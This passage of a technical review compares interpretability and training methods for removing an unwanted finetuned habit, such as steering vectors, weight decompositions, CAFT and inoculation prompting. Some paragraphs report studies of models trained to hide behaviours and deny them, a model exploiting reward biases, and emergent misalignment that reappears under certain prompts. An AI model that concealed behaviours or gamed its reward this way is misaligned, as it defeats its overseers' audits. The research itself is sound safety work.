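The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the researchers choose the constant c so that the multipliers add up to the budget k. Training adjusts the scores to improve the partly finetuned model on the chosen task. Suppose three rows have scores of 2, 0 and −1. With a budget of 1, their multipliers are about 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10. With a budget of 2, they rise to 0.93, 0.66 and 0.41. Because the budget keeps changing during training, the scores come to rank the rows in a way that works for both small and large selections. After training, the researchers keep the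 top rows in full and reset the rest to their base-model values.

Arora and colleagues used this method to study how finetuned behaviours spread beyond the training prompts. They trained LoRAs on narrow tasks, such as answering French prompts in German, answering pirate-style prompts like a pirate, or giving bad medical advice. They then tested whether the model showed the behaviour on other prompts, such as by answering English prompts in German. The company's problem is similar if the assistant learned to discuss submarines from documents about them and then began mentioning them in recipes.

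Keeping less than 1% of the weight change was enough to recover the behaviour on the intended prompts, while the spread to other prompts usually required more. For some datasets, keeping under 0.1% preserved the intended behaviour and almost eliminated the spread. But the result depended on the task and the model. In Qwen 2.5 14B, British spelling and bad medical advice reached other prompts as soon as they appeared on the intended ones, and the same happened in Gemma 2 9B with a task about upper and lower case.

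Such a small selection might lose the company's product facts. With 0.1% of the weight change, the models achieved nearly all of the improvement in loss on new examples of the task, but less of the improvement on the training examples. The difference presumably comes from memorised details, and product facts are such details. A style that applies to every answer should be easier to preserve.

The scores also depend on the task used to compute them. If the company used its original training data, rows that produce submarines would score well because they help predict the submarines in that data. The company would need examples of the style and the facts without submarines. Arora and colleagues also describe a version that learns from a grade for each answer, so the company could reward good answers that contain no submarines.

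As with steering vectors, rows that are enough to produce a behaviour may not be necessary for it. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) makes the converse point for finetuned image models. Undoing part of the update may reduce accuracy only slightly, even if that part could achieve a lot alone, because the remaining updates support the same predictions. The company should therefore test the rows it suspects by resetting them to their base-model values and counting the submarines.

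### Taking apart the whole weight matrix

Parameter decomposition splits a model's full weights, not just the change from finetuning. It represents each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components, trained so that the model needs as few of them as possible to process each text. Researchers can then remove any combination of the other components without changing the model's output on that text. This is a stronger requirement than SVD's because it depends on how the model uses its weights, not just on their values.

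Decomposing a whole model this way takes a lot of compute. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduces the compute needed by decomposing only what the model uses on chosen target texts. One catch-all component per matrix holds everything else. During training, the method switches off the catch-all by varying amounts on the target texts, so that the small components have to carry out the model's computation there, and leaves it on for ordinary text. Without training on ordinary text, the components could take arbitrary values in directions that the target texts never use, and removing them would have unpredictable effects on other texts.

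Vigouroux and Sharkey tried this on two lines of Python that a small language model had memorised. The model completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Their decomposition produced 248 components, some used for only one of the two lines. Removing the components specific to one line completely suppressed that line's completion. The side effects on other text were small, with a KL divergence below 0.01, where zero means that two models give identical next-token probabilities. When they decomposed the model without ordinary text, removing any of the components had large side effects.

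They also swapped the output directions of two pairs of components, leaving the input directions in place. The edited model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", and its predictions on most other text were essentially unchanged. Training did not optimise for this swap, so the result is good evidence that the components correspond to how the model stores the two associations.

The model had only 85 million weights outside its embeddings, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that short memorised sequences are an easy target, and that the method may miss mechanisms if the model has several for the same task. A broader target, CSS (the language for styling web pages), was harder to isolate. They found 1,638 components that process CSS in an even smaller model, but many were also active on other text, so removing them all would have damaged more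 than CSS. A submarine habit probably also shares components with legitimate discussion of submarines.

Larger models may need extra information to choose between possible decompositions. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, pair each weight component with a feature of the activations, similar to an SAE latent, and let the component act only when that feature is active. They applied the method to single matrices in models up to Qwen-3-8B. To test whether the components had clear meanings, they showed a language model four texts that activate one component and a fifth that activates another. For components from Gemma 2 2B, the language model picked out the fifth text 62% of the time, compared with 20% (chance level) for an earlier decomposition method. Cao and colleagues suggest using their method to find which mechanisms finetuning has changed, but leave this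 for future work.

### Naming a behaviour without locating it

Some researchers train models to describe a weight difference without splitting it into parts. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 rank-1 LoRAs, each teaching a model to bring up one topic when the prompt contained a secret code. They then trained one more LoRA, an adapter, on 4,660 of these models so that each model would correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?"

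On 100 held-out models, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the real topic. Another language model's guesses, based on answers to 20 ordinary questions, scored 1.38. The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. But it was essentially useless on a second set of models finetuned on news stories, and an adapter for news stories was equally useless for hidden topics.

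Training on more varied behaviours makes such adapters more general. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026) trained an adapter on hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including one that mentions tidal pools in any context, much as the company's assistant mentions submarines. They gave the adapter to an automated investigator and tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and have learned not to admit them. The investigator identified 59% of the behaviours with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

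On a model with 52 known habits of exploiting biases in its training reward, the adapter revealed 16, whereas the model reported only two without it. The adapter never identified the goal connecting the habits, which was to score well on that reward. A similar adapter could help the company discover other habits its assistant picked up along with the submarine behaviour, but it would only describe them in words, so the company would need another method to find the weights responsible.

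## Blocking the direction during finetuning

The methods described so far correct a model that already has the unwanted habit. If the company can repeat its finetuning, it could instead use a submarine direction during training so that the assistant learns less of the habit. Researchers have tried removing an unwanted direction from the activations during training and adding more of it, and either can work.

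### Concept ablation finetuning

Concept ablation finetuning (CAFT) comes from *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025). It has three steps:

1. Find directions in the activations that represent concepts the model shouldn't use for the finetuning task.
2. Finetune the model while projecting those directions out.
3. Run the finished model without the projection.

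The researchers found directions in two ways. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the activation differences between an ordinarily finetuned model and its base model varied most. They also searched through SAE latents. In both cases, they read the texts with the most extreme values along each direction and picked out the unwanted concepts.

If the chosen directions are perpendicular, have length 1 and form the columns of a matrix Q, the projection replaces an activation h with

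h′ = h − QQᵀh

With a single direction v, this is the projection from the section on activations. During training, it also changes the gradient. If g′ is the gradient of the loss with respect to h′, the earlier layers receive

g = g′ − QQᵀg′

For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and g′ = (1, 2, 3), then g = (−0.32, 0.24, 3), which has no component along v. Training therefore doesn't push the earlier layers to write more or less of v at that point. The finished model runs without the projection, so it can still use v much as the base model did, and the company's assistant should still be able to discuss submarines when a user asks.

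### Results on three tasks

The first task was to train models to write insecure code without making them misaligned on other subjects. With PCA directions, CAFT reduced the rate of misaligned answers 18-fold in a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights and 6-fold in a Mistral model with 24 billion. If the base models gave no misaligned answers, these are attenuations of 94% and 83%. SAE latents reduced the rate less. Models trained with CAFT could still write insecure code, and they were much less misaligned than models that learned to write equally vulnerable code from fewer examples.

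The other two tasks were multiple-choice tests with a misleading shortcut. In the gender task, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically, but in every training example the stereotype for the person's profession led to the same choice. In the double task, the model saw two questions at once and had to learn which one to answer, but both had the same correct choice in every training example. The researchers then reversed the correlation in the test questions, so a model using the shortcut would answer incorrectly.

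Ordinary finetuning failed on the gender task and on most versions of the double task. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and SAE latents worked better than PCA on these tasks. In an earlier paper, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) used only SAE latents. They completely eliminated the gender shortcut and succeeded in 10 of 16 versions of the double task. CAFT failed when the two questions were about subject-verb agreement and pronouns, because the researchers found it hard to isolate features for such similar concepts.

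The submarine habit is probably a harder case than these shortcuts. A model can answer every training question correctly without using gender, so blocking gender leaves it another way to fit the data. But if the training answers mention submarines, the model can't predict them well without learning to mention submarines too. Training will keep pushing it towards the habit, perhaps through directions that CAFT doesn't block.

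It is unclear how often finetuning gets around the block in this way. When Nadaf projected out the persona subspace during finetuning, misalignment was still only 0.024% after a second pass through the data, compared with 25.3% without the projection. However, the projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour.

### Blocking the weight change instead

Projecting out a concept during training can also interfere with the intended task if the base model needs the concept for it. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, therefore leave the activations alone and block only new changes to the weights. Their method, GRASP, starts with an ordinary LoRA finetuning run and takes the first singular directions u and v of each weight difference. It then discards the LoRA and starts again from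 the base model, changing each weight gradient G to

G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ

This prevents training from strengthening the link from v to u, but preserves any link the base model already had. On insecure code, GRASP eliminated misalignment and kept 98% of the performance gained on the task. On bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold.

GRASP doesn't require anyone to name the unwanted concept, but it assumes that this concept dominates the weight change. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the cosines of u and v with the true unwanted directions have a product of at least

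1 − 2m/(s√r) − (sampling noise)

Here s is the average strength of the unwanted push on the weights, m is the strength of the push from the task, and r is the number of roughly equal parts that make up the task. If s is five times m and r is 16, the bound is 0.9 before noise. But in the company's data, the formal style appears in every answer and could well account for most of the weight change. GRASP would then block the formal style but not the behaviour involving submarines.

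A softer approach penalises unwanted changes without forbidding them. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) adds a term to the loss that grows when selected latents move in the directions associated with misalignment. One of the best variants reduced misalignment by 95% and improved performance on the finetuning task. Penalising only the latents that rise, or only those that fall, worked less well than penalising both.

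### Why adding the direction can also work

Preventative steering, which *Persona Vectors* recommends, adds the unwanted direction during finetuning:

h′ = h + αv

After training, developers remove the vector. Suppose the training answers are easiest to predict when the activation's component along v is 3, and the base model's component is 0. Ordinary finetuning would change the weights to raise the component to 3. If developers add 3v throughout training, the weights don't need to raise it, and the component returns to 0 once the vector is removed. If they add 5v, training pushes the weights to lower the component by 2, so the finished model's component is −2, below the base model's.

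Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) observed this reversal in *Shifting the Gradient* when they finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers. At the start of training, the loss gradient ordinarily pushed activations towards the "evil" persona vector, but pushed them away from it when the vector was added. After training, the activations' component along the vector was 5.7 higher than the base model's in the ordinary model and 7.0 lower in the preventatively steered model. Adding a random vector of the same length barely reduced the trait.

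CAFT may sometimes work for the same reason. If the base model's component along an unwanted direction is −2 on ordinary text, projecting it to zero has the same effect as adding 2v. CAFT's developers later tested the projection's two effects separately: changing the activations and blocking the gradients. In one of their two models, changing the activations alone worked almost as well as the full method. In the other, it did nothing, but blocking the gradients alone recovered most of the benefit.

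Blocking gradients along a persona vector may be less effective than CAFT. When Grant and colleagues removed the gradient's component along the vector without steering, the model's "evil" score was 89.6 out of 100, compared with 90.0 after ordinary training. Forcing the component to point away from the trait lowered the score to 0.5. Finetuning may be able to produce the trait without the persona vector, because the vector comes from contrasting prompts and not from the changes finetuning has made, which CAFT uses to find its PCA directions.

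### What preventative steering costs

In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) tested a case similar to the company's problem. They taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its original training, which also made it hallucinate more. They brought hallucination back to its original level either by subtracting a hallucination vector while the finetuned model ran or by adding the vector during finetuning.

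| | Accuracy on new facts | Retention of new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | about 6% | – |
| Ordinary finetuning | 93% | 100% |
| Vector subtracted afterwards | 37% | 36% |
| Vector added during finetuning | 79% | 84% |

Subtraction also substantially lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, while preventative steering largely preserved it. The difference might be smaller for submarines, because subtracting a hallucination vector is especially likely to suppress new facts. Stating an unfamiliar fact is similar, for a model, to making one up.

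Suppression was weaker in other tests. In the three models that Tang and colleagues finetuned on trait data, sycophancy and hallucination were both at least 89% without preventative steering. The strongest steering lowered sycophancy only to between 28% and 76%, and hallucination only to between 70% and 95%. Tang and colleagues steered at one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered at all layers, which may explain part of the difference.

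When Tang and colleagues changed the steering strength, MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 points, but refusals changed much more. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering against hallucination lowered compliance with one set of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%. In Llama, steering against sycophancy had the opposite, unwelcome effect, raising compliance with the same requests from 8.2% to 11.9%.

Preventative steering can also stop a model from learning traits that developers want. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters, so that every example combined both traits. They chose a steering strength at which about half of the capitalisation remained (50.8% of the model's text, compared with 99.4% after ordinary finetuning), and the model's "evil" score fell from 91.9 to 37.5. Stronger steering prevented nearly all of the malice but also blocked the capitals. Steering could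 likewise weaken the company's formal style, since it appears in the same answers as the submarines.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) found a similar trade-off between suppressing a broad trait and learning a narrow one. Preventative steering reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 96.6% across four datasets, but on three of them the model also learned less of the narrow behaviour. For instance, after finetuning on bad medical advice, the model gave harmful answers to 29.7% of new medical questions with steering, compared with 51.7% without it. When the model was finetuned on harmless tasks, steering reduced its performance on them little or not at all.

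Steering during reinforcement learning, however, stopped a small Qwen model from improving at maths. Without steering, training raised its accuracy on GSM8K problems from 66.3% to 90.7%. With an "evil" vector added during training, accuracy was 66.0% at low strength and 38.3% at high strength. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers that it writes while the vector is active, so the vector may make the training data worse. This problem could also affect attempts to block habits like OpenAI's goblins, which came from reinforcement learning.

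Preventative steering may still help if the assistant already has the habit. Grant and colleagues took a model with a strong "evil" trait and trained it further on the same malicious data. With the vector added, its score ended 61 points lower than with ordinary further training. The company could try this on its existing assistant without starting again from the base model.

### Inoculation prompting

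Inoculation prompting has a similar purpose but needs no access to a model's activations. Tan and colleagues tested it on the maths answers in Spanish and capital letters from the first section. They put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, finetuned GPT-4.1, and tested it without the instruction. On unrelated chat prompts, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the training instruction named capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals. Inoculating against Spanish also reduced GPT-4.1's use of capitals, but not Qwen2.5-7B's.

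In a second experiment, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Tan and colleagues added the instruction only to the Spanish half, and the finished model reliably answered in French. The company could likewise put "You bring up submarines in every answer" before the examples that mention submarines and leave the others unchanged.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. To test this, they taught a model that it speaks Spanish when its prompt is "You are Bob". That prompt then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although it doesn't mention the language. A similar association between "Alice" and capital letters had a weaker effect.

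The loss measurements fit this explanation. Grant and colleagues found that inoculation prompts lowered the loss on malicious answers from 3.70 to 3.36, while the persona vector raised it to 3.97 at the strength they used, so the two methods work somewhat differently. Inoculation with a set of three prompts also removed almost none of an "evil" trait that a model had already learned, and single prompts removed only a little.

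The inoculated behaviour can also remain in the model and return with certain prompts. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" still brought out misalignment in a model inoculated during insecure-code training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that most strongly revive a behaviour put the model in internal states similar to those during inoculated training. An instruction not to mention submarines might therefore make the model mention them again. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) points out that wanted traits can also become tied to the training prompt, so the company should check that the formal style still appears without that prompt.

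Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the inoculation prompt with a LoRA. They first train this LoRA on the unwanted trait alone, then freeze it and keep it attached to the model while they train a second LoRA on the actual task. They then discard the first LoRA. In three experiments where they looked for prompts that trigger the trait, the basic version of this method introduced no new triggers, while inoculation prompting introduced many.

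Across nine pairs of wanted and unwanted traits, the basic version suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. Both of those methods balanced the two goals better than CAFT on average, though the margins of error were wide. The LoRA also worked for behaviours that a prompt couldn't produce, such as writing in a new cipher. A prompt can produce the submarine habit, since a model can easily follow an instruction to mention submarines.

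### What developers must know and control beforehand

Most of these methods require developers to know the unwanted concept before the training run they want to protect. The company might not have thought of submarines until its first assistant started mentioning them. CAFT with PCA and GRASP can help find the concept, but both require an ordinary finetuning run first. A vague description of the concept may not be enough. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a model learned a preference for an animal from seemingly unrelated data, and only sufficiently specific inoculation prompts suppressed it.

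Developers also have to control the training run. CAFT, GRASP and preventative steering require access to activations or gradients. Inoculation prompting only requires control of the training examples, so Tan and colleagues could use OpenAI's finetuning service. With all four methods, trying a different strength or prompt means training again. If the company instead subtracts a vector after finetuning, it can test a new strength on the same assistant within minutes.

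Developers who control the training data can also use simpler remedies. Kaczér and colleagues added 5% more examples to the finetuning data, which reduced emergent misalignment by 94.3% and left the narrow behaviour as strong as after ordinary finetuning. They chose examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. The equivalent for the submarine habit would be to mix in good everyday answers that don't mention submarines.

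## How the methods compare

No published study seems to have finetuned a model to bring up a topic in unrelated answers and then tested activation steering, SAE latents and weight edits on that same model. The company has to combine evidence from studies that each cover part of its problem.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* provides the closest comparison of weight steering with activation steering. Fierro and Roger used both to remove sycophancy that came from finetuning, and weight steering did better. Kassem and colleagues studied latents in models finetuned on particular topics, but they ranked ways of finding latents, not ways of removing a behaviour. The broadest comparisons cover prompting, finetuning, steering vectors and SAE latents, but they use a different task, from the AxBench benchmark.

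### AxBench

*AxBench* (Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, January 2025) tests methods for making an ordinary model work a given concept, such as terms related to apple trees, into its answers to unrelated instructions. A method that does this well gives the model a habit very similar to the submarine habit.

The benchmark has 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, there are 72 example answers that contain it and 72 that don't. A language model then grades new answers from 0 to 2 on three points: whether they contain the concept, whether they follow the instruction and whether they are fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

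score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any grade is zero, the score is zero. An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. Each concept has ten test instructions. The researchers use five to choose the steering strength and report the score on the other five.

The table shows averages over the two layers of each model. The figures come from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, who retrained the LoRAs with an improved procedure.

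| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (learned low-rank edits to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| ReFT-r1 (learned rank-one edit to activations) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE latent | 0.16 | 0.17 |

*AxBench* concluded that prompting works best, followed by finetuning, and that SAEs are not competitive. The SAE result was surprising because the concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly matched it. But the difference of means was only slightly better than SAEs. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, it beat the SAE latent in 58.7% of comparisons on individual concepts, counting ties as half a win, compared with 81.8% for ReFT-r1.

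The difference of means scored low, but steering vectors found in other ways can score much higher. In the follow-up, Wu and colleagues trained single vectors on the same concepts, and these averaged 0.65 across the two models with ordinary training and 0.72 with a new training objective. Adding one vector at one layer can therefore do at least as well as a LoRA. Vectors trained with an older objective scored about 0.19, so how researchers find a vector matters more here than whether they edit activations or weights.

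Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested their shift adapter, which learns one constant vector per layer, on the 500 concepts for Gemma 2 2B. The adapter scored above zero on 435 concepts, and a LoRA on 446. Directions extracted from activations without training improved the score on only 76 to 132 concepts, even though each direction's strength was chosen by the same rule as the trained methods' learning rates.

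### The reply of May 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because it relied on poor labels for the latents. They made new labels for latents in two layers of Gemma 2 9B from posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". Their method has four steps:

1. Record how often each latent is active in each post.
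2. Score how well this activity predicts each tag, ignoring tags with fewer than 50 posts.
3. Discard latents with a low "output score", an estimate of how well a latent can steer the model's output.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

They then clamped each latent to a high value while the model answered 20 AxBench instructions. With labels from several of the forums, the average score was about the same as AxBench's LoRA baseline but below prompting. In one example, with a latent for alcohol turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a warning about excessive drinking.

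The new labels are based mainly on what activates a latent, not on its effect on the output. When Jørgensen and Hansen left out the third step, the scores fell only modestly. This is somewhat at odds with *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), which cites earlier evidence that very few latents both detect a concept and control it in the output. The tags may have picked out unusual latents that do both.

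The higher scores seem to come from two changes, the choice of latents and the new labels. The selected latents steered better than random ones even with their original labels, and simple tags are easier to follow than long automatic descriptions. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate strength for each latent as well, and they describe AxBench as using one strength for all of them. Wu and colleagues' account of the procedure suggests that AxBench chose a separate strength for each concept, so the two studies may not have differed in this respect.

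AxBench's result still holds for someone who wants a particular concept and picks the latent whose automatic description matches it. The reply shows that not all latents fail, but its task was easier because Jørgensen and Hansen could choose concepts for which the SAE had a suitable latent. The company can't choose a concept other than submarines, and even an SAE whose other latents are good may not have a good one for submarines.

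The comparison with LoRA is also loose. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from *AxBench*, where it covers different concepts, and did not train LoRAs on their own concepts. If simpler labels improved prompting, they might have improved LoRA too. The method also did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

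### Adding a concept and removing a habit

These rankings may not apply to the company's problem, because AxBench tests methods by adding a concept to an ordinary model. Wu and colleagues point out that such a model is very unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge when answering a programming question, so a method has to overcome the model's normal tendencies. Removing the submarine habit returns the assistant to its base model's default behaviour, which may take a smaller or simpler change.

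The methods also have different information in the two cases. AxBench uses only one model, so it can't test the difference between a finetuned model and its base, or subtracting part of ΔW. Its LoRA learns from examples to produce a concept, while the company would subtract a LoRA or train one on good answers. Prompting does well on AxBench because chat models have learned to follow instructions, but an instruction not to mention submarines has to counteract finetuning that taught the assistant to mention them.

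Producing a behaviour and suppressing it differ even more for SAE latents, since the latents that best produced misalignment in Vetter and colleagues' experiments were not always the best at suppressing it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that its experiments did not test suppression, even with negative steering strengths, because they started only from answers without the behaviour.

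Wu and colleagues did test suppression, but of concepts that the prompt asked for. They rewrote the test instructions to bring out a concept, then either subtracted a trained vector or added a system prompt that forbade the concept. They reversed the concept grade, so an answer without the concept scored 2. The system prompt scored higher on every model. On Gemma 3 27B, for example, it scored 1.26, compared with 1.03 for the better of two trained vectors.

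The vectors did better than system prompts when users tried to override the system prompt. On 20 rules, such as including a telephone number, the best vector scored 0.73 in the 27B model and the better of two system prompts scored 0.28. The company could face a similar problem with long conversations or unusual requests. But a model scores well on this test by leaving out something the user wanted, which the company's assistant should not do when a user asks about submarines. The experiment didn't include SAE latents, differences of means or LoRAs.

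*Qwen-Scope* (2026), which describes the Qwen team's SAEs for its own models, includes a case closer to the company's problem. A Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by how active they were in the answer, found one for Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it. The Chinese disappeared and the English answer remained. This was a real unwanted habit that nobody had deliberately trained, but it is a single example with no other method for comparison. A latent for a language may also be easier to find than one for a habit of changing the subject.

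### Why rankings differ between studies

The ranking of methods varies even among studies that add behaviours. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that steering with a single SAE latent beat the difference of means on mathematical reasoning and matched it on following instructions. Steering with the latent at constant strength often made the model repeat single words, so Xie reduced the strength from token to token. Using constant strength alone, Xie might have reached the opposite conclusion about the same latent.

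*SteeringControl* (2025) argues that studies are hard to compare in large part because they use different datasets, ways of extracting directions and definitions of behaviours. A comparison within one study can also be unfair if some methods are tuned more carefully than others.

The choice of layer can determine whether a method appears to work. Azizi and colleagues found that on three of four tasks, the difference of means steered the model in the wrong direction at most layers, so a study that fixed one layer in advance could easily make the method look useless. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods and used layer 20 for every single-layer method because the developers of three of them had used it. This choice may have put the others at a disadvantage.

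Comparing methods at the same strength isn't fair either. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that SAE latents with many close neighbours in the dictionary need less strength than isolated ones, because pushing along one of them also activates its neighbours. Szablewski and colleagues saw a related problem in an informal check on their test models. Steering all the models at the lowest strength that suited any of them hid traces that were clear at each model's own setting.

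Comparisons are fairer when each method gets the same amount of tuning. Wu and colleagues allowed 72 training runs for each combination of method and objective on the smaller Gemma models, but they took their scores for SAEs and the difference of means from *AxBench* without any new tuning.

How the methods compare also depends on the amount of data. Yang and colleagues found that the difference of means kept a relatively large part of its effect with only a few examples, while LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more. This may explain the results in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, where Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had just 50 pairs of multiple-choice answers per behaviour. They steered Llama 3 8B towards five behaviours, including sycophancy, and counted how many answers to 50 open questions showed each one. The table shows my averages of their five success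 rates.

| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| No steering | 37.6% |
| Difference of means | 45.6% |
| LoRA | 46.4% |
| Difference of means refined with an SAE | 56.4% |

Here the difference of means did about as well as LoRA, although LoRA had easily beaten it on AxBench. Wang and colleagues' own method, the refined vector, removes latents whose descriptions are unrelated to the behaviour and adds related ones that the small dataset missed. They tuned four settings of this method separately for each behaviour, which may explain part of its lead.

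For the company, access to models matters as much as the number of examples. A method that can use the base model has an advantage over one that can use only the finetuned assistant, and a method that uses a clean version of the training data has a larger advantage. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a review, notes that training an SAE takes billions of activations, although developers can often download a trained one. Where none exists, researchers may have to leave the method out, as *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) did for Qwen2.5-7B.

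Choosing latents by their results on the test prompts makes SAEs look better than they are. Suppose a model misbehaves in 25% of its answers, and a researcher turns down 50 latents, one at a time, that have no effect on the behaviour. If the researcher measures each latent on 240 answers, the lowest of the 50 rates will be about 19% on average, by chance. If the base rate is zero, that is an apparent attenuation of 25%. Any method with many layers and strengths to choose from has this problem, but an SAE also has thousands of latents to choose from. Jørgensen and Hansen avoided part of the problem by choosing strengths on one set of answers and scoring on another.

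Studies often compare side effects without accounting for how much each method changed the target behaviour. In Yang and colleagues' results for Gemma 2 2B, LoRA and the difference of means lowered the grade for following the instruction by similar amounts (0.30 and 0.27), but LoRA raised the concept grade by 1.08 and the difference of means raised it by only 0.31. A written prompt raised the concept grade by 0.96 and lowered the instruction grade by just 0.11.

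The company would make the same mistake if it compared a steering vector at 50% attenuation with a weight edit at 90%.

### A fair test for the submarine habit

A fair test would start with a model that has learned several behaviours from the same finetuning data. In the running example, these could be the submarine habit, the formal style, the product facts and unprompted reminders about the warranty. The company wants to keep the reminders, so including them would test whether a method can remove one inserted topic without removing another. Kunda and colleagues trained a similar habit into their models, which used bullet points whether or not they suited the question, and this would make a good fifth behaviour.

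The researchers should train one version of the model on examples that nearly all show every behaviour, and another on examples that each show only some of them. Comparing the two would show how much a method depends on the behaviours varying separately in the data. They should also train a clean model on the same examples without the submarines. This model shows what a perfect intervention would achieve, and no method should have access to it.

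Each method would then compete only with methods that have the same access. One round could allow the finetuned model alone, the next could add the base model, and the last could add the training data. Within a round, every method would get the same number of generated answers for tuning, with separate prompts for three purposes:

- finding the direction, latents or part of the weights;
- choosing the layer and strength;
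- measuring the final result.

To match the methods at 90% attenuation, the researchers would adjust each one until the submarine rate fell from 80% to 80 − 0.9 × 78 = 9.8%. The rate on the final prompts will differ slightly, so they should also measure it at nearby strengths and interpolate. If a method can't reach 90% while keeping the text coherent, they should report the highest attenuation it can reach and also compare all methods at that level.

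At each level, they would measure retention separately for every wanted behaviour, along with general ability and answers to real questions about submarines. Each measurement needs a fair number of questions. Suppose one method retains 80% of the product facts and another 90%, giving accuracies of 70% and 77.5%. With 100 questions each, the 7.5-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points and could easily be chance. With 500 each, the standard error falls to 2.8 points.

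The comparison also needs simple alternatives: a written instruction, scaling down the whole of ΔW, a short finetuning run on good answers, and random directions or weight changes of matched size. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with other topics, training runs and models, because results for one trait have differed greatly between models of similar size.

### What each method requires

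The overhead of running each method depends partly on how a company serves its model. Wu and colleagues note that a LoRA adds no overhead once developers merge it into the weights, but merging is impractical when one server switches between many LoRAs for different customers. The same applies to weight edits. Activation steering doesn't have to act on every token if a small classifier controls when it is on. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) combines such a classifier with a direction built in advance from a few SAE latents, so the SAE doesn't have to run.

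In the table, "every input" means the method makes the same change whatever the text is about. Weight edits are always present, but the size of their effect depends on the input.

| Method | What it needs | Acts on every input? | Running cost | Main way it harms other behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Nothing beyond the finetuned model | Yes | A few extra tokens | Can make answers less relevant |
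| Subtracting a fixed vector | Contrasting texts, or the base model | Yes | Almost none | Shifts unrelated text and can remove other constant changes, such as style |
| Projecting out a direction | The same | Only where the activation has a component along it | Almost none, or none if built into the weights | Removes the topic where it is relevant |
| Resetting a component to the base model's value | The base model, running alongside | Only where finetuning changed the component | About double | Removes wanted changes along the same direction |
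| Turning down an SAE latent | A trained SAE and a way to choose the latent | Only where the latent is active, unless the method subtracts a constant | Running the SAE's encoder, or almost none for a constant | Affects everything else the latent represents |
| Turning down a crosscoder latent | The base model and a newly trained crosscoder | As for an SAE latent | Almost none for a constant, otherwise both models | Can undo wanted changes or weaken refusals |
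| Scaling down ΔW | The base model's weights | Effect varies | None | Weakens everything learned in finetuning |
| Subtracting a task vector or contrastive weight direction | One or two extra finetuning runs | Effect varies | None | Can damage related skills and general ability |
| Removing part of ΔW | The base model's weights and often training examples | Effect varies | None | The part may contain several behaviours |
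| TopKLoRA | A choice made before finetuning | Only where the latent is active | A small adapter | Removes latents that other behaviours share |
| Blocking or adding a direction in training | Control of the training run and a known direction | Not used after training | None | Can stop the model from learning wanted behaviours |
| Inoculation prompting | Control of the training examples | Not used after training | None | Can tie wanted traits to the training prompt |
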